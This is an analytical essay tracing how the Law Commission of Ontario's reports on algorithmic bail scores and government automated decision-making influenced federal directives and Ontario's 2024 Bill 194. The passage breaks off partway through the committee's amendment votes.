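# How the Law Commission of Ontario's AI reports under Nye Thomas influenced Canadian law reform

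## The Law Commission of Ontario and its first AI report, 2020

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) is an independent law reform body at Osgoode Hall Law School, part of York University in Toronto. Its staff research areas of law that may need changing, consult the people who work in them or are affected by them, and advise governments on what to do. Since 2020, much of that advice has been about how governments, police and courts should use artificial intelligence (AI), and what rules they should have in place before they start.

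The LCO cannot pass statutes, make regulations or order a police service to stop using software, and governments are free to ignore its advice, so it has to persuade them. It dates from 2008 and has a small staff, but it has connections through its Board of Governors, whose past and current members include deputy attorneys general, law deans and judges of the Ontario Court of Appeal (Law Commission of Ontario, *Our Team*, 2025). The Law Foundation of Ontario, the Law Society of Ontario (which regulates the province's lawyers) and Osgoode Hall Law School fund the LCO, according to a report on one of its roundtables (Law Commission of Ontario, 2025). Osgoode and York University also give support in kind (Law Commission of Ontario, *Regulating AI*, 2021).

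Nye Thomas has been the LCO's executive director since October 2015 and is responsible for its advice. Thomas previously ran policy at Legal Aid Ontario, which pays for lawyers for people who cannot afford them, and now sits on an advisory committee to the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner. Thomas shares the AI work with Ryan Fritsch, counsel since 2016, who leads the LCO's project on AI in criminal justice, and Susie Lindsay, counsel since 2018, who works on AI regulation and human rights.

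It is easy to overrate the influence of a body like the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO). A citation shows that someone knew of a report, but not necessarily that the report affected their argument. It is better evidence if a government or other body did what a report recommended, whether or not it credited the report. But if privacy commissioners, civil liberties groups and American researchers all asked for the same safeguard at about the same time, a government that adopted it may never have read the LCO's report. The strongest evidence would be a government adopting something only the LCO had proposed and acknowledging where the idea came from.

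### From arrest records to a bail decision

In October 2020 the LCO published *The Rise and Fall of AI and Algorithms in American Criminal Justice*, the first of three issue papers on AI in the justice system. It covers algorithmic risk assessments, which are statistical scores of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Courts and prison authorities use these scores in bail, sentencing or parole decisions, and the paper concentrates on bail in the United States. The LCO wrote in its summary that pretrial scores were probably the most widely implemented algorithmic tool in criminal proceedings anywhere, so there was a lot of experience to learn from.

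Thomas said in an interview for Law Times' *AI use in U.S. criminal justice reinforced racialized decision-making* that Canada was exploring the technology but did not yet have it in operation. That was true of AI tools, but Canadian prisons had used older, simpler risk scales for decades. In 2018, the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Ewert v Canada* that the federal prison service had failed to make sure its scales were accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

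A developer builds a bail score from records of past defendants' arrests, convictions, sentences, education and employment. The developer works out which features tended to go with a new arrest or a missed court date and gives each a weight. For a new defendant, the tool adds up the weighted features and returns a number. Somebody then has to decide where "low" ends and "high" begins. The LCO called this cut-off "an explicit policy choice" in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and Law Reform* excerpted in Slaw, a Canadian online law magazine. A table called the release matrix pairs each band of scores with a recommendation such as release, release on conditions, or detention. The judge sees the result and makes the order.

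Most of the LCO's concerns about law, as opposed to data, are about that matrix. They include what score justifies keeping someone in jail, whether the matrix fits the constitution and the bail statutes, and whether it takes account of local services. A matrix that pairs medium scores with supervised drug treatment, for example, is not much use in a town without a clinic. A statistician cannot answer these questions from the data, but in court the answers look like part of the science.

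The score is also easy to misread. Suppose police re-arrested 40 of every 100 past defendants who had a certain score. A new defendant with that score resembles that group, but a judge cannot tell from the score whether this person belongs with the 40 or with the 60. Silver and Christian's *Harnessing the Power of AI Technology*, the fullest outside commentary on the report, cites the scholar Kelly Hannah-Moffat's observation that lawyers and probation officers regularly make this mistake. The LCO also raised automation bias, people's tendency to trust whatever a machine produces. The Council on Criminal Justice's later *AI Taxonomy* (2026) eases this concern a little, reporting that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice.

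The report's best-known argument is "bias in, bias out". Arrest records show what police did, and only indirectly what the person did. If people in two neighbourhoods commit offences at the same rate but police patrol one twice as heavily, that neighbourhood may well produce about twice as many arrests, and a tool built on arrests will then score its residents as the greater risk. Leaving race out of the formula does not fix this, because the formula still uses arrests and criminal records, which correlate with race. The LCO quoted a description of such tools as "a sophisticated form of racial profiling". More than five years later, the Council on Criminal Justice made the same general point, that tools relying on past arrests and charges tend to reproduce racial and economic disparities.

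Whether a tool counts as biased can still depend on how its errors are counted. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that the news organisation ProPublica examined in Broward County, Florida. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) recounts that the overall share of errors was similar for Black and white defendants, but among people who were not arrested again, the tool wrongly put Black defendants in the high-risk category more often. For example, a tool could err on 30 people in every 100 in each of two groups, but wrongly flag 20 as dangerous and pass 10 as safe in one group, while wrongly flagging 10 and passing 20 in the other. The total error rates would be equal, but ten more people in every 100 in the first group would be wrongly flagged and could be jailed as a result. The LCO listed this problem, "the metrics of fairness", as one of its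 ten issues, but Silver and Christian do not discuss it.

*AI in Pre Trial Risk Assessment* (2020) sets out how supporters of the tools answered some of this. They argued that the scores predict better than people do, and that in policy simulations, courts that followed the scores exactly could release more defendants without more of them failing to appear or reoffending. Thomas told Law Times that American reformers had promoted the tools as a way to reduce racism in the courts, and the "fall" in the report's title refers to the failure of that hope.

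Secrecy makes the other problems harder to fix. To contest a score, a defence lawyer needs to know what data went into the tool, how each factor was weighted, and whether any seemingly neutral factor was a proxy for race or poverty. In *State v Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had relied on a COMPAS score that put Eric Loomis at high risk of reoffending. Loomis asked to see how the software worked, but the company refused, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his sentence. According to *Algorithms in the Justice System*, the court did not accept that being unable to examine the "black box" denied Loomis due process.

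Silver and Christian doubt that a Canadian court would rule the same way. They read *May v Ferndale Institution*, a 2005 Supreme Court of Canada decision, as giving offenders access to proprietary software information when it bears on a claim under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the country's constitutional bill of rights. If they are right, governments would have to build the tools themselves, buy only from companies willing to disclose this information, or use open-source software. Even with a right to the information, the accused would still need money for an expert to interpret it. This is partly why the LCO thought litigation could not replace regulation.

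The LCO closed the report with four open questions: whether Canada should have a moratorium on algorithmic risk assessments, what potential the tools have, whether they can advance equity, access to justice and efficiency, and what the path forward is.

### Should courts use the tools at all?

Lisa Silver and Gideon Christian responded to the report in a post on ABlawg, an Alberta law blog, in November 2020, about three weeks after it came out. They call the report one of the most comprehensive discussions of its subject to date and find its warnings extremely useful. But they object that it "begs the basic question" of whether the justice system should use machine intelligence in decisions that can change a person's life. They point out that even the LCO's call for broad public participation in designing the tools assumes that the tools should be designed at all.

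This is about half right. The question of whether to use AI at all does come up in the report. The moratorium comes first on the closing list, and the LCO warned against adopting "unproven and under-evaluated technologies" too quickly and wanted legal gaps closed before any tool came into use. Thomas told Law Times that the advice was about how to do it properly, "Or, if they should do it at all." Silver and Christian concede that the moratorium question appears to challenge the use of AI in the first place, though they think it is badly framed.

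A person can support a moratorium until the data improve and disclosure rules exist, and still expect courts to use the tools afterwards. Better data will not answer the objection that the state should not jail one person because of what similar people did. The LCO discussed when the tools might be used but said little about this objection in principle. Its summary refers to the issues that will arise "if, or more likely when," Canadian policymakers consider these tools.

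The principled objection has some support in Canadian law. Silver and Christian cite *R v Antic* (2017) and *R v Zora* (2020), in which the Supreme Court of Canada insisted on an individual approach to bail. They argue that a score built from data about groups cannot provide one, or may only seem to. They don't really settle how such a score compares with human judges, who also generalise when deciding bail in a hurry. The LCO had noted how much those decisions depend on intuition and personal preference. Anyone who says courts should never use a score must think either that it is worse than a judge's hunch or that it is wrong in a way the hunch is not. Silver and Christian seem to lean towards the second view, but they don't argue it at length.

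Silver and Christian's complaint about "due process" is weaker. They say the phrase is too narrow because a person's dignity and autonomy are at stake as well as fair procedure. But the report's first theme, as they quote it, names human rights and equality alongside due process. The LCO also discussed possible challenges under section 7 of the Charter, which protects life, liberty and security of the person, and section 15, which protects equality, as well as the right to counsel. Silver and Christian would put those rights first, so the remaining disagreement is about emphasis.

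Their point about transparency holds up best. They write that transparency and accountability let people see how a decision was made but do not protect them from it. A defendant could receive every line of code, understand why the score was high, and still spend the months before trial in jail. Disclosure helps only if a judge can then reject the score. The LCO did include the presumption of liberty among its best practices, which limits outcomes as well as procedure, but a principle for designers to incorporate is much weaker than a ban.

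Despite this, the two sides end up with similar positions, as both assume that AI will eventually be used. Silver and Christian conclude that Canada should first resolve the issues in the report and then "harness the power of AI technology" for equity and justice. The LCO later moved some way towards their question of whether to use AI. It asked Ontario for rules on prohibited uses, and Christian co-wrote one of its papers, *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (D'Andrea and Christian, 2025), which has a section headed "To use or not to use?"

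### Other early readers

Silver and Christian engage with the LCO's argument in detail, unlike most early works that cite it. The Law Times article is an interview that clearly presents Thomas's account of the American experience but does not test or apply it.

The Slaw column of February 2021 goes through all ten issues in the report. It adopts the argument that individual lawsuits cannot fix a systemic problem, adding the reason that people who benefit from a biased score will not sue over it. It also reduces the recommendations to the rule that AI output should count as a measurement and never as the decision itself. On the question that bothered Silver and Christian, the LCO, according to the column, "does not conclude that AI cannot be used in criminal justice". A second Slaw column, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2021), mentions the report only in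 passing before turning to the LCO's next one.

Few scholars appear to have taken up the report. A technology-and-society article on *Ewert* had cited it by September 2022, but the article's closing lessons come from the Supreme Court's judgment, with no visible influence from the LCO.

Other organizations had also published much of this advice already. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* sets out the general principle that courts should not detain anyone based on a tool alone, and covers the LCO's concerns about bias, transparency and accountability. *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American civil rights coalition, calls for community input, regular independent checks and a ban on tools recommending detention. In Canada, the Citizen Lab and the University of Toronto's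 International Human Rights Program, which had joined the LCO in a 2019 forum on the subject, published a human rights analysis of algorithmic policing a month before the LCO's report.

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American group that had once promoted risk scores, went further than the LCO. It had turned against the scores by the time the LCO wrote, and the LCO quoted its change of mind. In *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (November 2020), the institute argued that the tools cannot do what their makers claim. The LCO mainly added the Canadian context by examining how the American problems would look under the Charter and Canadian evidence law, and in light of the over-representation of Black and Indigenous people in the country's courts and prisons.

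D'Andrea and Christian wrote in April 2025 that AI risk assessment tools were still not in use in Canadian criminal justice. This does not show that the report had an effect, because the tools were not in use in October 2020 either, and a search of the legal press, Slaw and scholarly articles found no government that had dropped a plan for one because of the report. Governments have also not adopted the legal rules the LCO called for. Six years after the report, Fritsch and Thomas wrote that no Canadian government had enacted laws or regulations on the use of AI by police or criminal courts, as quoted by So (2026) in *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*.

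## Proposals for government AI and who took them up, 2021–2023

After its 2020 report on bail scores, the LCO turned to the use of AI in the rest of government. Public bodies in other countries were already using software to help decide who gets benefits, which families to investigate for child neglect and which claims look fraudulent. The LCO calls this automated decision-making (ADM), whether the software makes the decision alone or helps an official make it. It published reports on the subject in April 2021 and June 2022, and sent a submission to the Ontario government between the two.

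Canada had one set of mandatory rules written for such systems at the time, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021). The directive is an internal policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for the federal public service. It took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. Before automating a decision, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has about 60 questions on matters such as how high the stakes are, whether the people affected are vulnerable and whether the algorithm is hard to explain. The answers place the system on one of four levels. Every system needs tests for biased data and some recourse for people who object to a decision. Higher levels also require steps such as expert review, and at the top two levels a human has to make the final decision.

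In its April 2021 report *Regulating AI*, the Law Commission of Ontario praised the Directive but objected mainly to its narrow scope. No province had an equivalent, although provinces and the bodies under them run welfare offices, hospitals, schools, child protection and local police. The LCO called this "an extraordinary gap in public accountability". Within the federal government, the Directive applied only to administrative decisions about people outside government. It exempted national security systems and did not seem to cover predictive policing, facial recognition or bail scores. It also gave nobody a right to sue, and on this point the LCO quoted Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who wrote that directives "do not create actionable rights for individuals or organizations".

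Quebec closed part of the gap in September 2021, when it passed a privacy law that requires public bodies to tell people about fully automated decisions and, if asked, give reasons. The government had introduced the bill in 2020, before the LCO's report.

### Guidelines or law

A province could have filled the gap with guidelines. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, had listed more than 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines by April 2020. Supporters of guidelines argue that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules and that rules discourage investment. The LCO replied that guidelines are vague and unenforceable, and it cited American courts, which adopted risk scores for bail decisions before dealing with the legal problems.

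The Law Commission of Ontario proposed a "mixed model". A statute would set the basic duties, ministries and tribunals would have rules for their own work, and technical standards would cover things like data quality. This deals fairly well with the worry that AI changes faster than the law, because a duty to tell the public that a system exists will not go out of date, even if a technical standard for testing bias may do so in three years. Canadian Lawyer's *'The train is coming'* reported Thomas's view that Canada could still write its rules before the systems arrived, if it moved quickly.

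Slaw's column on the report began with the problem that regulations should be precise, but definitions of AI can be very broad. The LCO knew of the problem. A task force in New York City had failed to agree on a definition, partly because some members feared that a broad one would cover spreadsheets and internet searches. The LCO argued that lawmakers often face such problems and should choose an expansive definition anyway, but this dismisses the difficulty a bit too quickly.

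The report gives a better answer in a list from federal officials, which ranks software by its part in a decision rather than by the type of technology. The list starts with software that shows an official relevant information, then moves to software that scores or classifies a person, software that recommends an option, and software that makes the final decision. The LCO insisted that any definition include scoring tools. An official still signs the decision with these tools, but some of the most controversial systems, including fraud detection and child protection tools, work by producing a score or a flag.

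The LCO wanted the law to require a public register of government AI systems, a published impact assessment for each, regular bias audits, meaningful remedies and independent oversight. It was less sure who should provide that oversight, since privacy and human rights commissioners already did some of it.

The Law Commission of Ontario's *Accountable AI* (2022) makes 19 recommendations about AI in civil and administrative decisions. The first eleven mostly restate the case for legislation. The others add a human rights strategy, a provincial version of the federal Directive, training for judges and lawyers, and a limit on the government's immunity from lawsuits. Several involve only monitoring something, such as the rules of evidence, or meeting to discuss it, so it is hard to say whether anyone has followed them.

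### One benefits decision

Suppose an Ontario ministry uses software to compare social assistance files with payroll records. A recipient worked last summer and reported her wages. The software spreads those wages over the whole year, so she appears to have unreported income in the other months, and it flags her file. A caseworker accepts the flag and stops her payments. Australia's Robodebt program, one of the LCO's cautionary examples, made this kind of error on a large scale.

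The LCO's proposals would have required the ministry to list the system in a public register before using it and to publish an impact assessment describing its purpose, data and testing. An outsider might then have noticed the averaging.

The recipient should also get notice that software played a part in the decision. The LCO left open how much more the recipient should be told. In recommendation 13, it asked Ontario to write a directive and listed questions for the drafters, including whether people need to know what data the system used, how it weighted that data and whether a human was involved.

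She then needs an explanation she can use. She can't answer a letter that says only that the system found an irregularity, but if it says that the program averaged her wages over twelve months, she can send in her pay slips to show the mistake. The federal Directive already required a "meaningful explanation" but did not define the term, and the LCO listed this among the questions the Directive left unanswered.

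To contest the decision, she would use the existing routes, appealing to a tribunal and then perhaps going to court. Some scholars have proposed a separate legal right to contest AI decisions. The LCO decided against recommending one for Ontario because too many legal and technical questions were unresolved and it thought other reforms mattered more. The main weakness of the existing routes is their cost, which was also a problem for defendants contesting bail scores. The LCO warned that perhaps only the best-resourced litigants could challenge many of these decisions, which would exclude someone who has just lost social assistance.

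Suppose she wins her appeal but has already lost her apartment. She might sue the province for negligence. Ontario's Crown Liability and Proceedings Act, 2019 restricts negligence claims over the government's policy decisions, and the province could argue that its choice to rely on the software was such a decision. In Recommendation 16, the LCO says the province should not use the Act to bar claims about developing, deploying or relying on AI.

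If the benefit had been federal employment insurance, the Directive would already have required notice, an explanation and information about recourse, but it would not have given her grounds to sue.

### Ontario's framework

Ontario was working on its own rules before the LCO's first government report. By March 2021 it had an online catalogue of eight algorithmic tools, including a COVID-19 screening questionnaire for people entering courthouses. On 6 May 2021 it opened a public consultation on a "Trustworthy AI Framework", with commitments to "No AI in secret", government use of AI that the public could trust, and AI that would benefit everyone in the province.

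The dates offer little evidence that the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) influenced these three commitments, though they resemble its advice. The first fits its call for public registers, the second its call for safeguards and remedies, and the third its concern about discrimination. In its June submission to the consultation, *Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021), the LCO congratulated the province on the commitments, so the submission cannot have prompted them. *Regulating AI* had appeared only weeks before the consultation opened. The government had already written in its catalogue that public notice helps readers "hold accountable the unseen AI" behind services, and it had covered algorithmic bias in a 2019 discussion paper.

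The LCO could have had an earlier, less visible effect through workshops it ran in November and December 2020 with the Ontario Digital Service, the province's in-house technology unit. Officials there heard the LCO's concerns about human rights and due process, and the LCO heard about tight timelines, imperfect data and old regulations. The LCO used what it heard in its reports, so either side could have influenced the other.

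The advisory panel for *Accountable AI* also connected the LCO with government. Its twelve members included a senior manager in the Ontario government, a lawyer from the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) and a general counsel at the federal Department of Justice. People in relevant offices therefore knew the LCO's views, but their membership on the panel does not show whether they acted on them. *Accountable AI* includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the panel.

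The LCO's influence is more fairly judged by the proposals it made in June 2021 that Ontario had not already promised to adopt. The province published an action plan in September 2021 and draft principles in January 2022. *Accountable AI* sets out what the LCO still thought was missing in June 2022.

| Request in June 2021 | Position in June 2022 |
| --- | --- |
| No high-risk AI until the framework is in place | LCO still asking |
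| A framework in legislation and regulations | Draft principles and guidelines; LCO still asking |
| Mandatory registers and published impact assessments | Ontario had promised to improve its catalogue; LCO still asking for mandatory duties |
| Criminal justice tools included | LCO now asking for a separate criminal justice framework |
| Municipalities, agencies, courts and tribunals included | LCO still asking |
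| An expert task force | LCO still asking |
| Continued public consultation | Ontario had held further, targeted consultations |

The Law Commission of Ontario made its first request easy to carry out by supplying a list of high-risk systems that the province could adopt quickly. It borrowed the European Commission's draft list, added provincial systems such as tools for child welfare and housing decisions, and said that systems already running should not be exempt. A year later, Ontario had clearly met only one request in the table, for more consultation, which was already under way. The province did not legislate until 2024, with Bill 194.

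One other recommendation was taken up, by the LCO itself. In June 2022 it called for a "made-in-Ontario" human rights impact assessment, which it later produced with the OHRC and published in November 2024. The two bodies had announced joint work on AI with the Canadian Human Rights Commission in December 2021, so the LCO was partly recommending work it would do itself.

### The federal review

Treasury Board staff reviewed the Directive in 2022 and published their reasons, so it is possible to see which sources they credited. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, the staff paper that opened the consultation that spring, proposed several changes that the LCO had more or less asked for:

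- The LCO had complained that the Directive covered only services to people outside government. Staff proposed extending it to internal services such as hiring. They cited concerns from ministers' offices, academics and journalists, and news reports that the government had used automated tools to shortlist job candidates.
- The LCO had asked what a "meaningful explanation" was. Staff proposed a list of what an explanation must contain. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), a set of consultation slides, credits a French law of 2016 for the idea.
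- The LCO had wanted impact assessments to describe a system's purpose and objectives. Staff proposed new questions on why a department wanted to automate at all, and drew on the federal privacy commissioner's guidance on contact-tracing apps.

The paper does not mention the LCO in its text or references. It does cite Scassa's article on the Directive, an article the LCO had relied on heavily in 2021, and Scassa later sat on the LCO's advisory panel. Some of the overlap may come from both groups having read Scassa.

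The federal team probably knew the LCO's work all the same. Federal officials had supplied the list of decision types in *Regulating AI*. A web link in that report also still contains email tracking code with the address of Benoit Deshaies, one of the staff paper's three authors. The link must have passed through an email to him, which suggests that the two sides exchanged material while the LCO was writing. The only clear borrowing here is by the LCO from the Treasury Board. When staff later proposed to state explicitly that the Directive covers any system that makes an "assessment" about a client, they were clarifying a position they already held.

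The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Third Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists twelve final proposals and describes two rounds of consultation in 2022. It lists participants only by type, such as academics and civil society groups, so the LCO may have taken part. The review led to an updated Directive in April 2023. The current *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish an impact assessment before a system goes into production, as Secretariat staff had proposed.

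The twelve proposals leave out the LCO's more distinctive requests. The LCO had asked for an explicit promise that federal systems would comply with the Charter and human rights law, but the nearest proposal was a duty to complete a Gender Based Analysis Plus, the federal method for checking how a policy affects different groups of people. The LCO had also wanted reviewers from outside government for every system that needs review, but staff proposed only that departments publish the reviews or a summary. None of the proposals extended the Directive to policing or the criminal courts.

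The staff paper gives some support to the LCO's view that an internal policy is too weak. In the three years after the Directive took effect, departments published five impact assessments, although a 2019–20 count had found more than 300 AI projects across the government. Bitar and colleagues offer some innocent reasons for the low number. The Directive covered only systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some departments may not have known about the rules. Many of the 300 projects also probably made no decisions about individuals. Still, the Treasury Board Secretariat had never disciplined anyone under the Directive, and some departments had published assessments only after their systems were running.

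### Parliament, police boards and courts

In October 2022 the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics made recommendations that also resemble the LCO's. *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* calls for a public AI registry and a stronger Directive, with civil society groups taking part in impact assessments. It also calls for a moratorium on facial recognition by federal police and Canadian industries, unless they consult the privacy commissioner or a judge authorizes the use.

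The committee heard 33 witnesses and received eight briefs, and its list of recommendations does not attribute ideas to particular people. The resemblance between its register and the LCO's is weak evidence of influence, because Amsterdam and Helsinki already ran AI registers that any witness could have cited. The committee also went further than the LCO, whose register was for government systems, by recommending one for algorithmic tools used by "any entity operating in Canada".

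The federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. The bill was poorly suited to carrying out the LCO's advice because it targeted private companies and excluded federal government institutions, while the LCO's two reports were about government. It lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law.

The Toronto Police Services Board, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, adopted an AI policy in February 2022. Whether the LCO influenced the policy remains an open question. The LCO had asked for rules on police AI, but so had the Citizen Lab and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, so a resemblance between the policy and the LCO's advice would be weak evidence of influence. The submissions to the board's consultation and its staff's reasons for each clause would be better evidence.

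It is also unclear whether judges have used the two reports. The Law Commission of Ontario writes that courts, academics and governments frequently cite its work, but that claim covers everything it has published since 2008, including reports on class actions and defamation, and the Commission gives no example involving AI. The practice notices that Canadian courts began issuing in 2023 mostly concern lawyers using chatbots to prepare filings, which neither report addresses.

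## Ontario's 2024 law on public sector AI: what was asked for and what passed

In May 2024 the Ontario government introduced Bill 194, which contained the province's first statutory provisions on public sector AI. The LCO had been asking for such a law since 2021. The bill created the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA), which deals with cyber security, AI and children's data, and amended the province's freedom of information and privacy statute. The bill became law on 25 November 2024, after two days of public hearings and one day of voting on amendments. The LCO made two submissions and testified at the hearings, so its requests can be compared with the enacted text.

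### What the Act requires

The AI provisions run to about a page and a half. Section 5, which contains most of the content, requires public bodies that use an AI system to inform the public about it, set up an accountability framework and manage the risks. But the section applies only to organisations that the government names in a regulation, and only in circumstances that a regulation describes. Regulations also determine how much the public must be told, what the framework must include and which uses are prohibited.

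In the earlier example, a ministry's software wrongly averages a benefit recipient's wages over the year. EDSTA does not require the ministry to disclose the software until a regulation covers both the ministry and this use. The regulation would also have to require enough detail for an outsider to notice the averaging. The government could make such a regulation without going back to the legislature, and a later government could undo it the same way.

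Chris Glover, the New Democratic Party (NDP) member who led the opposition's questioning, counted 52 uses of "regulation" in the bill and one of "transparency". He complained that ministers would make the rules behind closed doors. Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible, replied that the government has to be "nimble and agile" because the technology changes quickly, according to the transcript of the first hearing (Ontario Legislature, 2024). McCarthy added that the government would publish proposed regulations on a public registry, which partly answers Glover's complaint.

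Patricia Kosseim, the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner (IPC), had a more precise objection. She accepted that regulations are useful for detail, but pointed out that a regulation needs a basis in the statute. The Act probably provides that basis for much of what the LCO wanted, since an "accountability framework" could cover almost anything, including an impact assessment. But a regulation could not create a new officer of the legislature, so leaving one out of the Act did more than postpone the decision on independent oversight.

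### The LCO's ten recommendations

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) first responded in June 2024 with eleven recommendations. Its *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024) criticized the bill for leaving out things the province had already promised in its Trustworthy AI Framework, such as a process for challenging decisions made with AI. The November 2024 version reduced the list to ten recommendations. The first seven included draft statutory wording that a legislator could have copied into an amendment, and the other three called for public commitments from the government.

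Ontario's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive gave the province another way to meet some of these requests. It took effect on 1 December 2024, less than a week after the bill became law. The directive is an internal policy that requires ministries and provincial agencies to manage the risks of their AI systems and disclose that they use them.

| LCO request, November 2024 | EDSTA as enacted | Does the directive supply it? |
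| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A preamble committing Ontario to trustworthy AI, including human rights and procedural fairness | Preamble mentions privacy, but not human rights or procedural fairness | Partly: principles for ministries and agencies |
| 2. Police, courts and tribunals covered, and section 5 applied to every public sector entity | Section 5 applies only to entities named in regulations | No |
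| 3. A public registry of all AI systems, and notice to people affected by AI decisions | A duty to inform the public, with details left to regulations; no registry | Partly: disclosure of AI use |
| 4. A standard accountability framework with an impact assessment covering privacy, human rights and procedural fairness | A duty to have a framework, with contents left to regulations | Partly: risk assessment |
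| 5. Risk categories, with independent audits, explanations and other safeguards | A duty to manage risks; no categories | Partly: risk management |
| 6. An independent AI commissioner, and a named official responsible for each system | No AI commissioner; no named officials | No independent commissioner |
| 7. A public review of the Act within two years | None | No |
| 8. Public consultation on which uses to ban or restrict | Regulations may ban uses; no consultation required | No |
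| 9. No high-risk AI before the rules are ready, and no exemption for existing systems | None | No |
| 10. Priority for an impact assessment tool, a risk framework, prohibitions and a governance strategy, with public input | None | Partly: risk management for ministries and agencies |

The legislature adopted none of the seven proposed amendments, but the directive does at least part of what the LCO recommended. It fits an older recommendation particularly well. In 2022, *Accountable AI* called for a provincial version of the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

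It is much harder to say that Ontario did so because of the LCO. The province already had the federal model and its own draft principles. The LCO's November submission came only about two weeks before the directive took effect, almost certainly too late to shape it. The LCO had criticised the directive's federal counterpart because a government can change an internal policy without a vote, and Ontario's directive has the same weakness. It also does not cover municipalities, school boards, hospitals or children's aid societies, which deliver many of the services the LCO was worried about.

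### Does the Act leave out the police?

The LCO's most prominent complaint was that the bill excluded the criminal justice system, where the LCO thought the riskiest uses of AI were. In its June submission, it attributed the exclusion to EDSTA's definition of "public sector entity", which relies mainly on the lists of institutions in Ontario's two freedom of information statutes, one provincial and one municipal. The LCO wrote that neither list includes police services, courts or tribunals.

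This is wrong about most policing, which the definition does cover. The municipal statute lists police service boards, and people routinely use it to request police records. The provincial statute covers ministries, and the Ontario Provincial Police is part of the Ministry of the Solicitor General. It also covers many provincial tribunals. The definition clearly omits courts. The LCO's wording would have named police services separately from their boards, which might have prevented arguments about who has to comply.

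The LCO was still right to worry about how the law would work in practice. A police board can be a public sector entity yet have no duties under section 5, because no regulation has named it. McCarthy told the committee that the government would start with school boards, hospitals and children's aid societies. The OHRC described the problem more accurately when it asked the government to add policing and social assistance to those priorities.

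The second half of the LCO's recommendation would have fixed this by applying section 5 to every public sector entity that uses AI. Ontario can still bring most police AI under the Act by regulation. The province would need new legislation only for the courts and any other body outside the definition.

### The hearing of 15 November

Thomas and Lindsay testified on the second day of hearings. Thomas argued that governments no longer had to guess how to regulate public sector AI, because other places had tried and made mistakes that Ontario could avoid. Stéphane Sarrazin, a government member, asked whether it was better to pass a law now and adapt it later through regulations. Thomas agreed in principle but said the bill "just isn't quite at the starting line yet" (Ontario Legislature, 2024).

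Thomas called the European Union's AI Act, which is about 140 pages long, overregulation. Aris Babikian, another government member, said that a 140-page bill was impractical and that regulations were the best place for the witnesses' suggestions. Thomas replied that the LCO wanted only a few basic rules in the statute. George Comrie, an engineer and small-town mayor on the same panel, took much the same view. He said the Act should set out principles, regulations should provide the next level of detail, and some matters should be left to professionals.

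Charles Finlay, who runs the Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, disagreed and wanted the bill passed without delay. He argued that the Charter, Ontario's human rights legislation and other statutes were already "a sufficient guardrail" for the regulations. Kristyn Wong-Tam, an NDP member, then asked the LCO why existing rights law was not enough.

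Lindsay gave two reasons. First, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and parts of the United States have similar human rights protections, and governments there had still used discriminatory AI systems. Second, human rights law is usually enforced only after someone has been harmed and brings a claim. The chair then cut Lindsay off because time had run out.

The second reason is the stronger one. Finlay was right that public bodies have to obey human rights law whether or not EDSTA mentions it, and Ontario's Human Rights Code overrides other provincial statutes unless they expressly provide otherwise. But that does not require a ministry to test its software before using it. Someone who loses benefits because of a biased score can't bring a claim until they find out that there was a score.

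The day before, Alfred Fung, a policy analyst at the OHRC, had told the committee about a British system for ranking patients waiting for liver transplants. By Fung's account, people under 45 had practically no chance of getting a liver, the administrators had not noticed, and someone on the waiting list had to examine the problem. An assessment that asked about age before the system went into use might have caught it. Lindsay's foreign examples are weaker evidence for the LCO's particular remedies, because they show that rights law did not prevent the harm but do not show that an impact assessment would have prevented it.

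Other witnesses also disagreed more about detail than about principle. Kosseim wanted the Act itself to require AI to be valid, reliable, safe, privacy-protective, transparent, accountable and "human rights-affirming", and to ban some uses outright. She told the committee that the LCO, the OHRC, the Ontario Bar Association and Teresa Scassa all supported putting guardrails in the statute. The Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents technology companies, agreed with the principles and said clear rules help its members see where the government is going. Technation, another industry association, accepted the principles but opposed writing bans into the Act at that stage. IBM endorsed the bill but wanted to look at international practice before taking a position on the principles.

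The Vector Institute, an AI research organisation in Toronto, also supported the bill. But its representative observed that the AI provisions were mostly "enabling structures" whose effects would depend on later regulations, and Thomas criticised the provisions for much the same reason.

### How the amendments failed

Amendments were due by 5 p.m. on Tuesday 19 November, two working days after the LCO testified. The legislature had also limited the time for the bill, so members could not change an amendment once the committee met. The committee had 32 numbered amendments when it went through the bill on 21 November, according to the Ontario Legislature (2024) transcript.

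The committee passed both government amendments by six votes to one. They updated the minister's title and removed the Legislative Assembly from the definition of a public sector entity. Of the other 30 amendments, all proposed by the NDP, the committee defeated 27, Glover withdrew one, and the chair ruled two out of order.

The NDP's four main AI amendments each lost by one vote to six:

- Amendment 4 would have required a governance framework that protected privacy and human rights, with risk assessments before public bodies developed or used AI. It would also have required public notice and consultation with the IPC before the government made regulations.
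- Amendment 10 would have added the results of compliance assessments to the information that public bodies give the public.
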